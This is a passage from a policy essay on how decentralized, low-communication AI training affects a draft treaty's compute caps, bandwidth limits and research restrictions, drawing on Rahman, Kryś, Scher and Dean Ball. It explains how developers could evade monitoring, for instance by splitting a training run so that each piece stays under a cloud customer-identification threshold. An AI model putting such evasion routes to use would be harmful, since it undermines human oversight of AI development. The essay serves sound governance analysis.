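Cutting bandwidth from 100 to 10 megabits per second raises the cost 90-fold, far more than the memory limit does. But the average American household downloads at 310 megabits per second, so a cap of 10 would slow ordinary connections about 30-fold. Rahman calls this burden extreme and recommends against the cap. A developer with hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of chips at each site could easily pay for a faster line, and there are too many internet customers for anyone to audit. A state could also exempt its own sites. Caps that apply only inside declared sites would be easier to enforce, because inspectors can check the equipment, and they would not slow the public's internet.

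#### Limits on research

The draft restricts research into distributed or decentralized training that would allow the development of superintelligence outside monitored facilities. The treaty body would class each line of research as controlled, meaning that governments monitor it, or prohibited. Countries could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Any approved run above 10²² FLOP could use only techniques on an official list, and the draft counts ways of dividing the work among chips as techniques. The treaty body could therefore keep low-communication methods out of declared runs.

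Such limits can't undo what researchers have already published, including the descriptions of DiLoCo, SparseLoCo and Covenant-72B, and a run at 10²⁴ FLOP needs little beyond those. A ban could hinder larger runs more, because the losses from using hundreds of sites are still high and nobody has tested the methods at full scale. A covert developer would have to do those tests alone. Verifiers would also lose the public experiments that estimates like Rahman's depend on, unless the treaty body allowed some of the work to continue under supervision.

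Restricting this research could do considerable harm to science, because the same methods have many ordinary uses. They let companies train where electricity is available and keep a run going when hardware fails. Kryś and colleagues add that the methods could make private data, such as conversations or readings from cars, available for training, because owners could help train a model without handing the data over. The draft exempts research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, but the exemption wouldn't cover a better general training method. Scher and colleagues cite precedents for restricting research, such as American controls on encryption, which lasted until 1996, but say these show only that governments can adopt a rule, not that it will work.

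### Do compute thresholds still make sense?

The policy writer Dean Ball doubts that compute thresholds can last. In Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, written soon after the 2024 veto of a Californian AI bill, Ball argues that a fixed threshold covers more and more developers as computing gets cheaper. Raising it doesn't solve the problem, because smaller models keep gaining the abilities of older, larger ones. Training across several data centers, which Ball calls "decentralized", also weakens thresholds. If a rule requires cloud companies to identify only customers who use more than a certain amount of computation, anyone who wants to stay anonymous knows how small to make each piece of a run.

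Ball was cautious about the technical claim. It was unclear at the time whether a run could combine data centers with different owners or different kinds of chips, and Ball thought a network of millions of personal devices was unlikely. Covenant-72B has since combined hardware from many owners, and Google has trained one model on two kinds of chips, so the technical claim is stronger now.

The argument works best against rules that apply to one site or one customer at a time. It works less well against a limit on a run's total FLOP, because dividing the work doesn't change the total. The draft treaty also restricts research to address Ball's point about efficiency. Ball would probably see that as another mistake, since the essay compares attempts to control AI to the war on drugs and warns that they would drive development out of sight. Ball would rather governments build institutions that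 can cope with capable AI wherever it comes from.

Kryś and colleagues agree that low-communication training makes dividing a run among cloud providers easier, and that work on identifying customers and monitoring their use is progressing too slowly. But they stress that the new methods change how developers can use chips without reducing the number they need. The largest companies can adopt any improvement too, and will still have far more hardware. Kryś and colleagues therefore expect export controls to remain useful, and suggest focusing them more on memory and on the networking equipment inside servers.

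The two positions rest on different standards for success, so they conflict less than they seem to. An export control can let some chips through and still succeed if it leaves a rival with substantially less computing power, whereas a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP fails if 32 chips get through and someone uses them for long enough. Today's records and inspections can count chips well enough for an export control, but the ban would require a nearly complete count of hardware that manufacturers have already sold.
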